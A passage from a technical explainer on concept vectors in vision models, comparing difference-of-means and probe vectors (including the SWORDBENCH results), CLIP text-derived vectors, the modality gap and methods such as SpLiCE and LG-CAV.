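Penalising the SVM vector could also harm normal performance. In VGG16, doing so lowered accuracy on X-rays without added brightness from 78% to 69%, while penalising the difference of means left accuracy at 78%. For the timestamp, accuracy on clean images fell by one point with the SVM vector and two points with the difference of means.

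ISIC2019 also contains real artefacts, such as plasters on the skin. The researchers pasted plasters from some photographs onto others to test whether the network relied on them. Correcting VGG16 with the difference of means reduced the plasters' relevance from 51% to 31%, while the SVM reduced it only to 46%. Accuracy on images with plasters was almost the same for both, at 79% and 78%, but the uncorrected network already reached 75%, so there was little room to improve.

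### SWORDBENCH

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared 16 ways of computing a concept vector on the final image vectors of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, which have 768 numbers each. Three of the 16 are the difference of means under different names. They left the image models unchanged and trained a small classifier on the models' output. They normally used 500 positive and 500 negative examples per concept. To remove a concept, they subtracted each image vector's projection onto the concept vector.

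Besides the AUC and collateral damage (in percentage points of accuracy), they report the F1 score, which combines two things: how many of the images flagged by the vector contain the concept, and how many of the images with the concept it flags. Their other metrics concern side effects and removal:

- *Maximum similarity* is the highest cosine similarity between a concept's vector and that of any other concept in the dataset. Lower is better.
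- *Cross-concept robustness* is the share of a concept's AUC that survives the most harmful removal of another concept. If removing "beard" lowers the AUC for "moustache" from 0.90 to 0.72, and no other removal is worse, the robustness is 0.8.
- *Steering disparity* is the share of the accuracy lost to an artificially added concept that is still missing after removal. If a watermark lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% and removal brings it back to 85%, the disparity is 5/20 = 0.25. A value of 1 means that removal didn't help, and higher values mean that it made things worse.

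The first large test used the celebrity photographs in CelebA. The classifier predicted whether the person was labelled male, and the researchers removed each of the other 39 attributes in turn:

| Model | AUC, SVM | AUC, difference of means | Maximum similarity, SVM | Maximum similarity, difference of means | Collateral damage, SVM | Collateral damage, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
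| DINOv2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 15.3 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 17.6 |
| SigLIP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 11.3 |

The SVM vectors were better on every measure and in every model. Their cross-concept robustness on DINOv2 was also higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.82. Logistic regression detected the attributes as well as the SVM did, but caused slightly more damage, between 0.35 and 1.27 points.

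Much of the damage from the averages comes from the choice of task. CelebA is a severe test for averages because the classifier predicts whether a person is male, which is strongly associated with many of the other attributes. In the training photographs, 99.96% of the people with a moustache are labelled male, compared with about 39% of those without one. If the effects of the two attributes add up, the difference of means for "moustache" contains about 0.6 of the vector for "male", the same proportion as in the earlier example with cars and roads. Removing the "moustache" vector from a clean-shaven face therefore also removes some of the information that the classifier needs.

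Low damage doesn't show that the SVM vector removed the moustache, though. Removing a random direction from 768 dimensions would also do very little damage. The earlier example with stripes and bright light shows how a probe can leave a concept in place. There, adding stripes changed the activation by (1, 0), and the best probe vector was (1, −0.8). Subtracting the projection onto that probe vector turns the change into

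(1, 0) − (1 / 1.64) × (1, −0.8) = (0.39, 0.49)

This is still 62% as long as the original change, and a new classifier could use it to recognise stripes with 59% accuracy. Removing the difference of means would make the two groups' averages identical, and accuracy would fall to the 50% expected by chance.

Zaigrajew and colleagues measure how well removal works only on images to which they added the concept themselves, because ordinary photographs don't come with a matching version that lacks it.

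### Undoing a watermark

For that test, they used ImageNet-W, which overlays a transparent word on a photograph. They trained the classifiers on pictures watermarked with the correct class name, so that the classifiers would use the text. They then put the word "husky" on pictures of cats and "church" on pictures of goldfish. SigLIP's accuracy fell by 16 points on the cats and 12 on the goldfish, and CLIP's by 42 and 24. DINOv2 was unaffected, which they suspect is because it never learned to connect images with text.

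Here the difference of means was better at restoring the accuracy. The table gives the steering disparity for vectors computed from images of all ten classes, each with and without a watermark:

| Model and watermark | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, "husky" on cats | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| SigLIP, "church" on goldfish | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| CLIP, "husky" on cats | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
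| CLIP, "church" on goldfish | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

The probes detected concepts at least as well as the difference of means did. For "church" in SigLIP, the SVM had an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the difference of means. But removing the SVM vector recovered 31% of the lost accuracy, compared with 81% for the difference of means.

These percentages are rough because each class has only 50 test photographs. SigLIP's losses of 16 and 12 points correspond to eight cats and six goldfish, and CLIP's correspond to 21 cats and 12 goldfish. The difference of means did better in all four comparisons, so its advantage is less likely to be due to chance.

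The difference of means also did better than both probes in every comparison when the researchers put the watermarks on a different set of images, so its advantage doesn't depend on pairing each image with its own watermarked copy. For "husky" in CLIP, for example, the disparity was 0.36 with the difference of means, 0.63 with the SVM and 0.44 with logistic regression. The advantage of the difference of means usually narrowed when all the examples came from the affected class. In that setting, logistic regression did slightly better than it for "husky" in SigLIP (0.09 against 0.11) and for "church" in CLIP (0.00 against 0.08). The narrowing makes sense if variation between classes is one of the distractors that tilt a probe.

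The gap between detection and removal was even wider for images with added noise or blur. In SigLIP, the SVM and the difference of means both detected shot noise perfectly (AUC 1.0), but their steering disparities were 1.1 and 0.96, so neither removal helped much. Subtracting a vector may hide that an image is noisy, but it can't restore details the noise has destroyed.

### Why the results conflict

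Co-occurrence is the best-supported explanation. The CelebA and watermark tests used the same SigLIP image vectors and the same removal method, but removing the difference of means caused 11.3 points of collateral damage in the CelebA test and at most 0.08 in the watermark test. We would expect this drop if the watermark, unlike the CelebA concept, doesn't occur together with other attributes. The classification tasks also differed, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of co-occurrence.

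Waterbirds provides a closer test. To compute the vector for "land", Zaigrajew and colleagues compared land birds on land with land birds on water, so the kind of bird largely cancelled out. They did the same for "water" with water birds. In CLIP, the difference of means caused 3.4 and 1.9 points of collateral damage for the two backgrounds, compared with 5.6 and 4.7 for the SVM. The difference of means also caused less damage than the SVM in SigLIP, but more in DINOv2. The researchers consider the dataset low-quality because the "land" and "water" vectors are nearly opposite, so on their own I would give these results less weight than the CelebA ones.

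The skin photographs in SWORDBENCH support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In the training images, rulers appear in 81% of malignant cases and 31% of benign ones, so a vector for "ruler" can easily pick up signs of cancer. On DINOv2, removing the difference of means led to an average loss of 9.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the SVM. On CLIP, the losses were almost equal, at 4.4 and 4.1. These averages cover only four artefacts and have wide margins of error.

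An exception in the opposite direction also fits this explanation. In an earlier version of their paper, Pahde and colleagues corrected a ResNet-18 that used brightness as a shortcut. Accuracy on brightened X-rays was 74% with logistic regression and 73% with the SVM, but only 67% with the difference of means. They suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with brightness.

The choice of layer may affect the size of the gap. Pahde and colleagues mostly corrected networks in one of the last three convolutional layers, where the difference of means often did clearly better. They corrected the vision transformer at its last fully connected layer, which is closer to the final image vectors used in SWORDBENCH, and there logistic regression did about as well. But the architecture changed along with the layer, so their effects can't be separated. The layer also can't explain why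 the ranking reversed within SWORDBENCH, because that benchmark uses final image vectors throughout.

The method of removal probably matters too. Subtracting a projection deletes everything along the vector, and the classifier isn't retrained to adapt. RR-ClArC continues to train the network, which can then learn to get any useful information in the vector from other directions. A contaminated average should therefore do less harm with RR-ClArC.

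One experiment in SWORDBENCH supports this. It used Counteranimal, which has photographs of animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed all the background vectors from CLIP's image vectors and trained a new classifier on the result. Accuracy in unusual surroundings rose by 1.9 points with the SVM and 1.4 with the difference of means, a much smaller gap between the methods than on CelebA. However, the background vectors also overlapped much less than the CelebA ones, so retraining may not be the only reason the gap was smaller.

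### Sparse autoencoders and other alternatives

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a small number of features. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. The autoencoders in SWORDBENCH have 24,576 features, of which at most 64 are active for an image. Researchers can compute a concept vector from the features and translate it back into the original 768 dimensions.

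Zaigrajew and colleagues tried this with several methods. *S&PTopK* selects 16 features, trains a logistic regression on them and translates the weights back. *AurA* doesn't need an autoencoder. It calculates each neuron's own AUC for the concept, ignores neurons at or below 0.5 and gives the others a weight of 2 × (AUC − 0.5). *LAT* subtracts a negative example from each positive one, scales the differences to length 1 and finds the main direction along which they vary. The results for SigLIP were:

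| Vector | AUC on CelebA | Collateral damage on CelebA | Disparity, "husky" on cats | Disparity, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 0.86 | 11.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Difference of means, autoencoder features | 0.86 | 10.4 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| S&PTopK | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| AurA | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| AurA, autoencoder features | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
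| LAT | 0.66 | 25.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Averaging autoencoder features instead of neurons hardly reduced the damage on CelebA and made the watermarks harder to undo. This isn't surprising, because an average over features still includes every feature that accompanies the concept. Selecting a few features reduced the damage, but S&PTopK recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to the watermarks.

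AurA on ordinary neurons was the best compromise, with little damage on CelebA and a good result for one of the two watermarks. Its vectors for different attributes were as similar as those computed from differences of means, so high similarity doesn't always lead to collateral damage. AurA's vectors are similar whatever they represent because it never gives a neuron a negative weight.

Low collateral damage can also be misleading for AurA with autoencoder features. On DINOv2, its collateral damage was only 0.01 points, but its maximum similarity was 1.00. The vector for a typical attribute was practically identical to the vector for some other attribute, so it can't have represented either attribute cleanly.

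LAT was a poor detector but the best at undoing the watermarks' effect, as long as each watermarked image was paired with its clean version. When the pairs no longer matched, its disparities in SigLIP rose to 3.1 and 2.2, so removing the vector did more harm than the watermark itself. LAT also caused the most damage in the table on CelebA, where the researchers had to pair different people at random.

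### Choosing a vector for each use

Probes work better for detection when there are enough labelled images, as Pahde and colleagues concede. They add that probes may also suit post-hoc concept bottleneck models, whose final classifier can compensate for vectors that point in slightly wrong directions.

The number of images needed depends on the data. Zaigrajew and colleagues computed vectors from 10 to 500 examples of each kind. On CelebA, the averages stopped improving at about 300, while the SVM and logistic regression were still gaining AUC at 500 and their vectors for different attributes were still becoming less similar. With watermarks, the averages settled after 50 to 100 examples. More images therefore mostly help the probes. A difference of means that has stopped changing may still contain "male" as well as "moustache".

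For measuring a concept, the difference of means works better if the concept varies independently of everything else, either because someone added it at random or because the negative examples match the positive ones in other respects. The evidence for this comes from synthetic birds and a two-dimensional example, since SWORDBENCH doesn't test sensitivity. With ordinary photographs, computing both vectors is safer. If they give TCAV scores on opposite sides of 0.5, the images don't support a conclusion about the concept. If the concepts that appear alongside it are labelled, one could fit a joint regression instead.

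The best way to remove a concept is to add the artefact to randomly chosen images and use the difference of means. This is easy for a timestamp or a watermark, but hard for a moustache. If only ordinary photographs are available and the model can't be retrained, an unmatched difference of means is risky. A probe vector will probably do less damage, but it may leave much of the concept behind. Either way, the test needs images without the concept, to measure the damage, and images in which the concept points to the wrong class, to check that the model has stopped using it.

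## How is a concept vector made from words?

Collecting labelled images is often the hardest part of computing a concept vector. Text-derived vectors avoid this step, and researchers can also transfer them to image models that were not trained on text.

### Why a caption can classify images

CLIP learns from batches of N images with their captions. The two encoders turn each image and each caption into a vector of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* describes batches of 32,768 pairs, which allow more than a billion combinations of an image and a caption. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of all the others. For an image vector xᵢ with the caption vector yᵢ, the loss is

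−log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way, and training minimises the average of the two.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. The temperature τ, which CLIP also learns, controls how much small differences in similarity affect this probability. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.25 with the only other caption. The right caption then gets a probability of 51% at τ = 1 and 99% at τ = 0.01, which is roughly the value of τ when CLIP's training ends.

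This fraction has the same form as multiclass logistic regression, with the caption vectors as weights and no bias. A new classifier therefore needs only new captions. To tell zebras from horses, we encode "a photo of a zebra" and "a photo of a horse" and pick the caption whose vector is more similar to the image's. This is called *zero-shot classification* because it uses no labelled images of the classes. CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 this way, without any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

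A caption vector acts as a filter, in the sense used earlier, during training because the loss depends on how well the vector picks out the right images. The loss doesn't require an activation to move along the "striped" vector when someone adds stripes to the photograph.

### From a word to a vector

The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Put the concept's name into several templates, such as "a photo of a zebra" and "a sketch of a zebra".
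2. Encode each caption and average the results.
3. Subtract the mean text vector, computed over a large vocabulary.
4. Divide by the length.

Each image vector gets matching treatment: subtract the mean image vector, then divide by the length. If t is the averaged caption vector, x the image vector, and μ_T and μ_I the two means, then

v = (t − μ_T) / ‖t − μ_T‖ and z = (x − μ_I) / ‖x − μ_I‖

and the image's score for the concept is v·z.

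Averaging over templates reduces the influence of any one wording, much as averaging over photographs reduces the influence of any one background. It can also improve classification, according to *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 templates, including "a blurry photo of a", "a cartoon" and "a photo of my". For contexts that can occur with any object, such as "in a tree", *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) combined seven templates with the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the 7,000 results. Writing "object" in place of the class names worked about as well.

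The two means depend on which words and images are averaged. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, average the image vectors of MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Canizales and colleagues average over the images they want to explain, some of which are satellite pictures. This seems better for unusual images, because subtracting the mean of everyday photographs would not remove the features that satellite pictures share from their activations.

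The method works best for short descriptions without negations. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negations and gives uneven weight to the words in a long query. To find orange cats that are not indoors, they therefore encoded "cat", "orange" and "indoors" separately and set a threshold for each. Bhalla and colleagues found that the vectors of antonyms don't point in opposite directions, so reversing a concept's vector doesn't produce the vector of its opposite.

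### The modality gap

Step 3 is there because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, even though its training pulls matching pairs together. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, called this separation the *modality gap* and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For 5,000 captioned photographs in CLIP, the distance was 0.82, where the largest possible distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2.

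Liang and colleagues traced the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors to two causes. First, a deep network's outputs tend to lie in a narrow cone, even before training. In a ResNet with random weights, the vectors of any two inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so the two encoders' outputs start out apart. Second, the contrastive loss keeps them apart when the temperature is low. Moving CLIP's image and text vectors closer together increased the loss at τ = 0.01, but closing the gap became more favourable at higher temperatures. When they reduced a model's initial gap to 0.04 and then trained it, the gap grew to 0.75, compared with 1.30 after training from an ordinary start.

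Liang and colleagues suspected that mismatched pairs, such as images with wrong or interchangeable captions, contributed to the second cause. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) tested the loss without such pairs by replacing the text encoder with a second image encoder and giving both encoders identical pictures. They aligned the encoders' outputs before training, but afterwards a linear classifier could identify perfectly which encoder had produced a vector. A separation can therefore arise without text or mismatched pairs. But the distance between the averages was only 0.06, so this experiment doesn't explain why CLIP's gap is so large.

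More recently, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) described what the gap consists of in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. They start from the idea that if images and text share a concept, the feature for that concept should have the same average squared activation for images as for captions. They trained sparse autoencoders on six text-aligned models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, with a small penalty that favours such features.

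Most of the resulting features were active for both images and text. A few very strong ones were active for only one of the two and behaved like constant offsets. Other one-sided features carried information found only in images or only in text, such as poor cropping in a picture or patterns of names in a caption. When the researchers removed all the one-sided features, the image and text vectors merged into one region. Image–text retrieval hardly changed in five of the six models, but it got somewhat worse in the smaller CLIP model.

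The penalty affects this result, because autoencoders trained without it mixed the two kinds of information more. In tests on artificial data, however, the penalty didn't create shared features where none existed. The analysis also applies to the autoencoders' reconstructions, which leave out 11% to 26% of the variance in the original vectors. The account is compatible with the earlier ones, which explain how training produces a gap, not what it contains.

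### What centring repairs

Subtracting the two means is called *centring*. Suppose a text-aligned model gives each input four numbers. The first is the part that all texts share, the second is the part that all images share, and the others stand for stripes and wheels:

| Input | Original vector | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| The word "striped" | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) |
| The word "wheels" | (3, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) |
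| Photograph of stripes | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Photograph of wheels | (0, 3, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5) |

Before centring, the word "striped" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the word "wheels" but only 0.1 with the photograph of stripes. The raw mean of labelled images had the same problem. After centring, the word and its photograph match exactly. (The two concepts become opposites only because there are just two of them.)

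The original vectors still classify correctly, since "striped" has a similarity of 0.1 with the photograph of stripes and 0 with the photograph of wheels. They are much worse for removing a concept. Subtracting the projection onto the original "striped" vector turns the photograph of stripes into (−0.3, 3, 0.9, 0), which keeps nine tenths of the stripes and adds −0.3 in the coordinate that belongs to text.

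Multiplying out the centred vectors, before dividing by their lengths, shows what each mean contributes:

(t − μ_T)·(x − μ_I) = t·x − t·μ_I − μ_T·x + μ_T·μ_I

When researchers rank images by one concept, only the first and third terms vary, so subtracting the mean text vector lowers the scores of images that resemble text in general. When they choose between concepts for one image, only the first two terms vary, and subtracting the mean image vector lowers the scores of words that fit every photograph. The final division by length also changes the scores, so the separation between these two effects is only approximate.

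Centring removes a constant offset, but it can't remove information that varies from one image or caption to the next. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that image and text vectors remained clearly separated after their means were shifted together. This separation matters most when researchers add text vectors to image vectors. In one example, they searched for a sapphire by starting with the vector for a picture of a ruby and adding the text change from "red" to "blue". Using the full text vector gave a result unlike any real image's vector, while using only the features shared by images and text gave one much closer to real images.

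### Reaching a model that never saw text

DINOv2 and an ordinary ResNet have no text encoder, so their activations can't be compared with a word directly. Moayeri and colleagues solved this by translating activations into CLIP's space. They ran the ImageNet training photographs through both models and fitted a matrix W and an offset b so that

Wᵀa + b ≈ x

where a is the model's activation and x is CLIP's image vector for the same photograph. The fit minimises the squared error and needs no labels or captions. A fifth of the photographs was roughly enough. Once the map exists, any number of words can be compared with the translated activations.

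The same calculation gives a concept vector in the model's own space. The score of a translated activation for a text-derived vector v is

v·(Wᵀa + b) = (Wv)·a + v·b

so Wv is the vector that detects the concept in the original activations, apart from the scaling that cosine similarity adds. With an exact least-squares fit, Wv is also what one would get by training a least-squares probe to predict v·x, CLIP's own score for the concept. The map is in effect a way to train probes for every possible word at once, with CLIP supplying the labels. These vectors are therefore filters, and distractors can tilt them just as they tilt other probes.

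Moayeri and colleagues tested zero-shot classification with models of about 25 million parameters trained only on ImageNet. On a task with 17 broad categories, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy. In a few tests, a translated model beat the roughly three times larger CLIP model that supplied the text vectors. Colour was the clearest case, but that test had only 11 images, each a uniform patch of one colour.

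Text-derived vectors were also tested on RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs labelled with 28 attributes. The vectors detected these attributes in a ResNet-50 with an average AUC of 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Parts of objects were detected best and colours least reliably, so good results on plain patches didn't carry over to photographs. A concept bottleneck model built on the 28 scores classified 93.8% of the images correctly, compared with 94.5% for a classifier that used the true attribute labels. But random directions can also support an accurate bottleneck model, so the AUCs are better evidence about the vectors than the bottleneck model's accuracy.

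Most models did only slightly better than chance at recognising digits. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned to tell digits apart, since this hardly helps with ImageNet. The map could also have caused the poor results, because it was fitted on photographs in which digits rarely matter. A probe trained on labelled digits would help to decide between these explanations. If it succeeded, the information would be in the activations and the map would have lost it. The text vectors may also contribute, since CLIP itself struggled with handwritten digits.

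How the map is fitted also matters. When Moayeri and colleagues fitted it to classify ImageNet photographs instead of to reproduce CLIP's image vectors, accuracy rose by about 5 points on tasks related to ImageNet but fell by about 11 on unrelated ones. A map fitted for classification can lose any information that doesn't help separate the classes.

### Imitating CLIP's scores for one concept

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, train a separate vector for each concept. They take a pool of unlabelled images and calculate how similar CLIP's vector for each image is to the concept's text vector. Then they adjust a vector v in the other model until its cosine similarities with that model's activations match CLIP's scores:

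loss = average over images of [cos(v, a) − s]²

where s is CLIP's score for the image. The score also indicates how strongly the concept is present, while an ordinary label is only yes or no.

The two models' similarities have different ranges, so matching them directly may not improve the vector. Huang and colleagues first rescale CLIP's scores to have the same mean and standard deviation as the similarities between the other model's activations. For example, suppose CLIP's scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the other model's similarities have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A CLIP score of 0.24 is two standard deviations above the mean, so it becomes 0.70.

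This is close to what the linear map of Moayeri and colleagues does implicitly, but LG-CAV has to repeat the training for each concept. Its full version also needs labelled positive examples, because one component gives more weight to images whose similarity to those examples is consistent.

Huang and colleagues report that LG-CAV produced better vectors than earlier methods in nine networks. They measured each vector's accuracy on labelled images and its cosine similarity to the gradient of a class that should depend on the concept, using a language model to match concepts with classes. The second measure can give a correct vector a low score. If a network recognises zebras without using stripes, an accurate "striped" vector should have little similarity to the zebra gradient.

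### Writing an image as a sum of words

A separate score for every word gives a long list in which many entries overlap. SpLiCE, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, instead looks for a few words whose vectors add up to the image's vector. The vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large set of web captions, after the removal of near-duplicates. If the columns of C are the centred word vectors and z is a centred image vector, SpLiCE finds the weights w that minimise

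‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

The penalty λ sets most of the weights to zero and usually leaves 5 to 20 words. Allowing negative weights would make the sum slightly more accurate, but they often belong to words for things that aren't in the picture, and a description such as "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

In SpLiCE, giving weight to one word can reduce the weight of another. In a photograph of a zebra, for example, "zebra" may get the weight that "striped" would otherwise get. A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean that the concept is absent from the activation, so SpLiCE is better suited to describing images than to measuring one chosen concept.

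The method assumes that CLIP's vectors combine by addition, which is a useful but rough approximation. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures on one blank image and fitting the combined image's vector as a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate vectors. For ImageNet, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to an even mixture, but the sum had a cosine similarity of only 0.76 with the combined image's actual vector.

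The final decompositions kept much of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy, but their cosine similarity with the original vectors was often no higher than with a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues think that what the decompositions miss is mostly non-semantic information. It could also include visual content that one or two words can't express, since adding the names of ImageNet's animal species to the vocabulary improved the results considerably.

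SpLiCE can reveal unexpected patterns in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled images, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". The researchers then looked through the class's 600 pictures and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

They also used it to remove concepts. Setting the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for CelebA images lowered zero-shot accuracy at recognising glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. But this edit replaces the activation with a sum of word vectors, so it also discards whatever those vectors don't capture.

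### Does the vector find the concept in images?

Computing a text-derived vector requires no labelled images, but testing it does. The checks for image-derived vectors also apply, including the AUC on new images and a hard test set that separates the concept from its usual surroundings. CLIP may have learned to associate cars with roads because they appear together in captions, and a vector that reproduces its scores will have the same association.

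Bhalla and colleagues found that the decomposition of a photograph with a sign included the text on the sign. A test of the "zebra" vector should therefore include pictures that contain the word "zebra" but no zebra.

If the vector does badly in another model, the problem could be the text vector, the map or the model's activations. Scoring the same images with CLIP's image encoder tests the text vector without the map. Training a probe on the other model's activations tests whether they contain information about the concept. If both work well, the map is probably the cause.

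Moayeri and colleagues also tested the map in the opposite direction. They took each class's weight vector from three ImageNet models, translated it into CLIP's space and had a language model turn it into a single word. People judged the word relevant to pictures of the class in 92% to 95% of cases. This is encouraging for the classes the models learned to predict, but it doesn't show that the map works for other concepts.

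### Does the studied model use the concept?

Neither the linear map nor LG-CAV's imitation of CLIP uses the model's output, so even a vector with a high AUC may represent information that doesn't affect that output. To check whether it does, researchers have to change the activation and run the rest of the model.

Canizales and colleagues translate an activation into CLIP's space, erase some concepts there, translate the result back and check whether the prediction changes. They look for two kinds of explanation. An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others in the vocabulary are erased. A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction, which suggests that the model relied on the setting.

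To keep the search manageable, the method relies on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never changes a prediction that was already preserved. In tests, restoring up to ten random concepts left the prediction unchanged in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the model and class. The abductive explanations are therefore often less reliable than their definition implies.

Erasing a concept from CLIP's space also doesn't guarantee that it is gone after the return trip. Canizales and colleagues tested this with ridge probes trained on labelled images, for which 1 means that the concept is present and 0 that it is absent. The table gives the "horns" score for a hand-picked set of images:

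| Model | Original activation | Translated and back | After erasing "horns" | After erasing "wings" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Erasing "horns" had a much larger effect than erasing "wings", so the edit was fairly specific. But it removed only about a third of the score that remained after translation. In another example, erasing "wheels" lowered the "wheels" score from 0.92 to 0.79, while erasing "ears" lowered it to 0.84, so that edit was hardly specific. Canizales and colleagues count the check as passed if the score falls, which is a lenient standard.

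In VGG19, translating the layer's activations to CLIP's space and back removed more than half of the "horns" score, even without erasure. The layer has 4,096 dimensions and CLIP's space has 512, so a linear map can't preserve everything. A fair test therefore compares the prediction after erasure with the prediction after translation alone. Canizales and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring that an image keep its prediction when they translate it without erasure.

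They also had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge whether the concepts in each explanation were relevant to the class. VGG19 had the lowest share of plausible explanations, but they suspect this is due to its poor map rather than the model's reasoning. Plausibility is a weak test because a sensible-looking concept may have no effect on the model, and an irrelevant one may be a shortcut the model uses. When CLIP classified satellite pictures of annual crops, the most widely shared explanations included "fairy" and "coal". Testing those vectors on labelled images would help show whether CLIP was relying on something strange or the words misnamed what the vectors detected.

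## When do images represent a concept better than text?

A vector made from photographs of cars and a vector made from the word "car" can both be useful, so calling one more meaningful requires a standard. One test is whether the vector ranks images correctly, with cars above everything else. Another is whether its scores match human judgements, so that images people find alike in some respect get similar scores. A third is whether it predicts how the model's output changes when a car appears or disappears. A vector can pass one test and fail another. Most direct comparisons of images and text use the ranking test.

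The source of a vector is also easily confused with how the model was trained. A difference of means is computed from images even in CLIP, which learned from captions, and a word vector can be translated into DINOv2's space even though that model learned from images alone. So if SigLIP does better than DINOv2, that doesn't show that words make better concept vectors than photographs.

### One caption or sixteen photographs

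*Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) compares text prompts with example photographs on the easy task of telling dogs from cats. In CLIP, text prompts for the two animals classified 99.6% of the images correctly. One example photograph of each animal gave 84.2% accuracy, and 16 of each gave 99.7%.

Herzog and Wang attribute the poor result with one photograph to ambiguity. A picture of a cat on a sofa could be an example of cats, sofas or indoor lighting, while the word "cat" leaves no such doubt. More photographs help because their details differ. Suppose the concept contributes a vector of length 1 to each activation, and the other details of a photograph contribute a random vector of length 2 at a right angle to it. After averaging n photographs, the squared length of the details falls from 4 to about 4/n, so the average has a cosine similarity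 with the concept of

1 / √(1 + 4/n)

This is 0.45 for one photograph and 0.89 for 16. The calculation assumes that the details are unrelated across photographs. If every cat is on a sofa, the average also includes the sofa.

Text can also help when only a few photographs represent each concept. Herzog and Wang encoded "a photo of" followed by each ImageNet class name and found the directions along which these text vectors varied most. They kept half as many directions as CLIP's embedding space has dimensions and compared images only along those. Over 11 datasets, including pets, aircraft, textures and satellite pictures, this raised CLIP's accuracy with one photograph per class from 43.4% to 50.7%. With averages of 16 photographs per class, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.5%.

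With 16 photographs, however, a probe based on Fisher's linear discriminant reached 79.5% without any text, and restricting the directions added only 0.1 points. Text adds little here because the discriminant already estimates from the photographs which variation to ignore. With one photograph per class, it cannot estimate the variation within a class and does no better than the average.

Restricting the directions can also remove information that a search needs. It made the rankings slightly worse when the task was to find driving scenes with the same weather or time of day. Class names mostly describe the main object, while weather and time of day depend on the whole scene.

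### Models trained with and without captions

Herzog and Wang also compared four image models without using text prompts. SigLIP 2 learns from captions like SigLIP, but its training includes an additional goal that uses images alone. The table gives the average accuracy over the 11 datasets, in per cent:

| Model | Trained on | Average, 1 photograph | Average, 16 photographs | Discriminant, 16 photographs |
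|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 43.4 | 73.5 | 79.5 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 57.3 | 82.5 | 85.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions and images alone | 58.0 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 59.6 | 78.2 | 83.3 |

DINOv2 was the best model with one photograph per class, but SigLIP overtook it with two or more. CLIP was behind DINOv2 throughout. SigLIP and CLIP were both trained on captions, so captions alone can't explain the ranking. The models also learned from different data, as Herzog and Wang point out. In SWORDBENCH, the SVM detected the CelebA attributes about equally well in SigLIP, CLIP and DINOv2.

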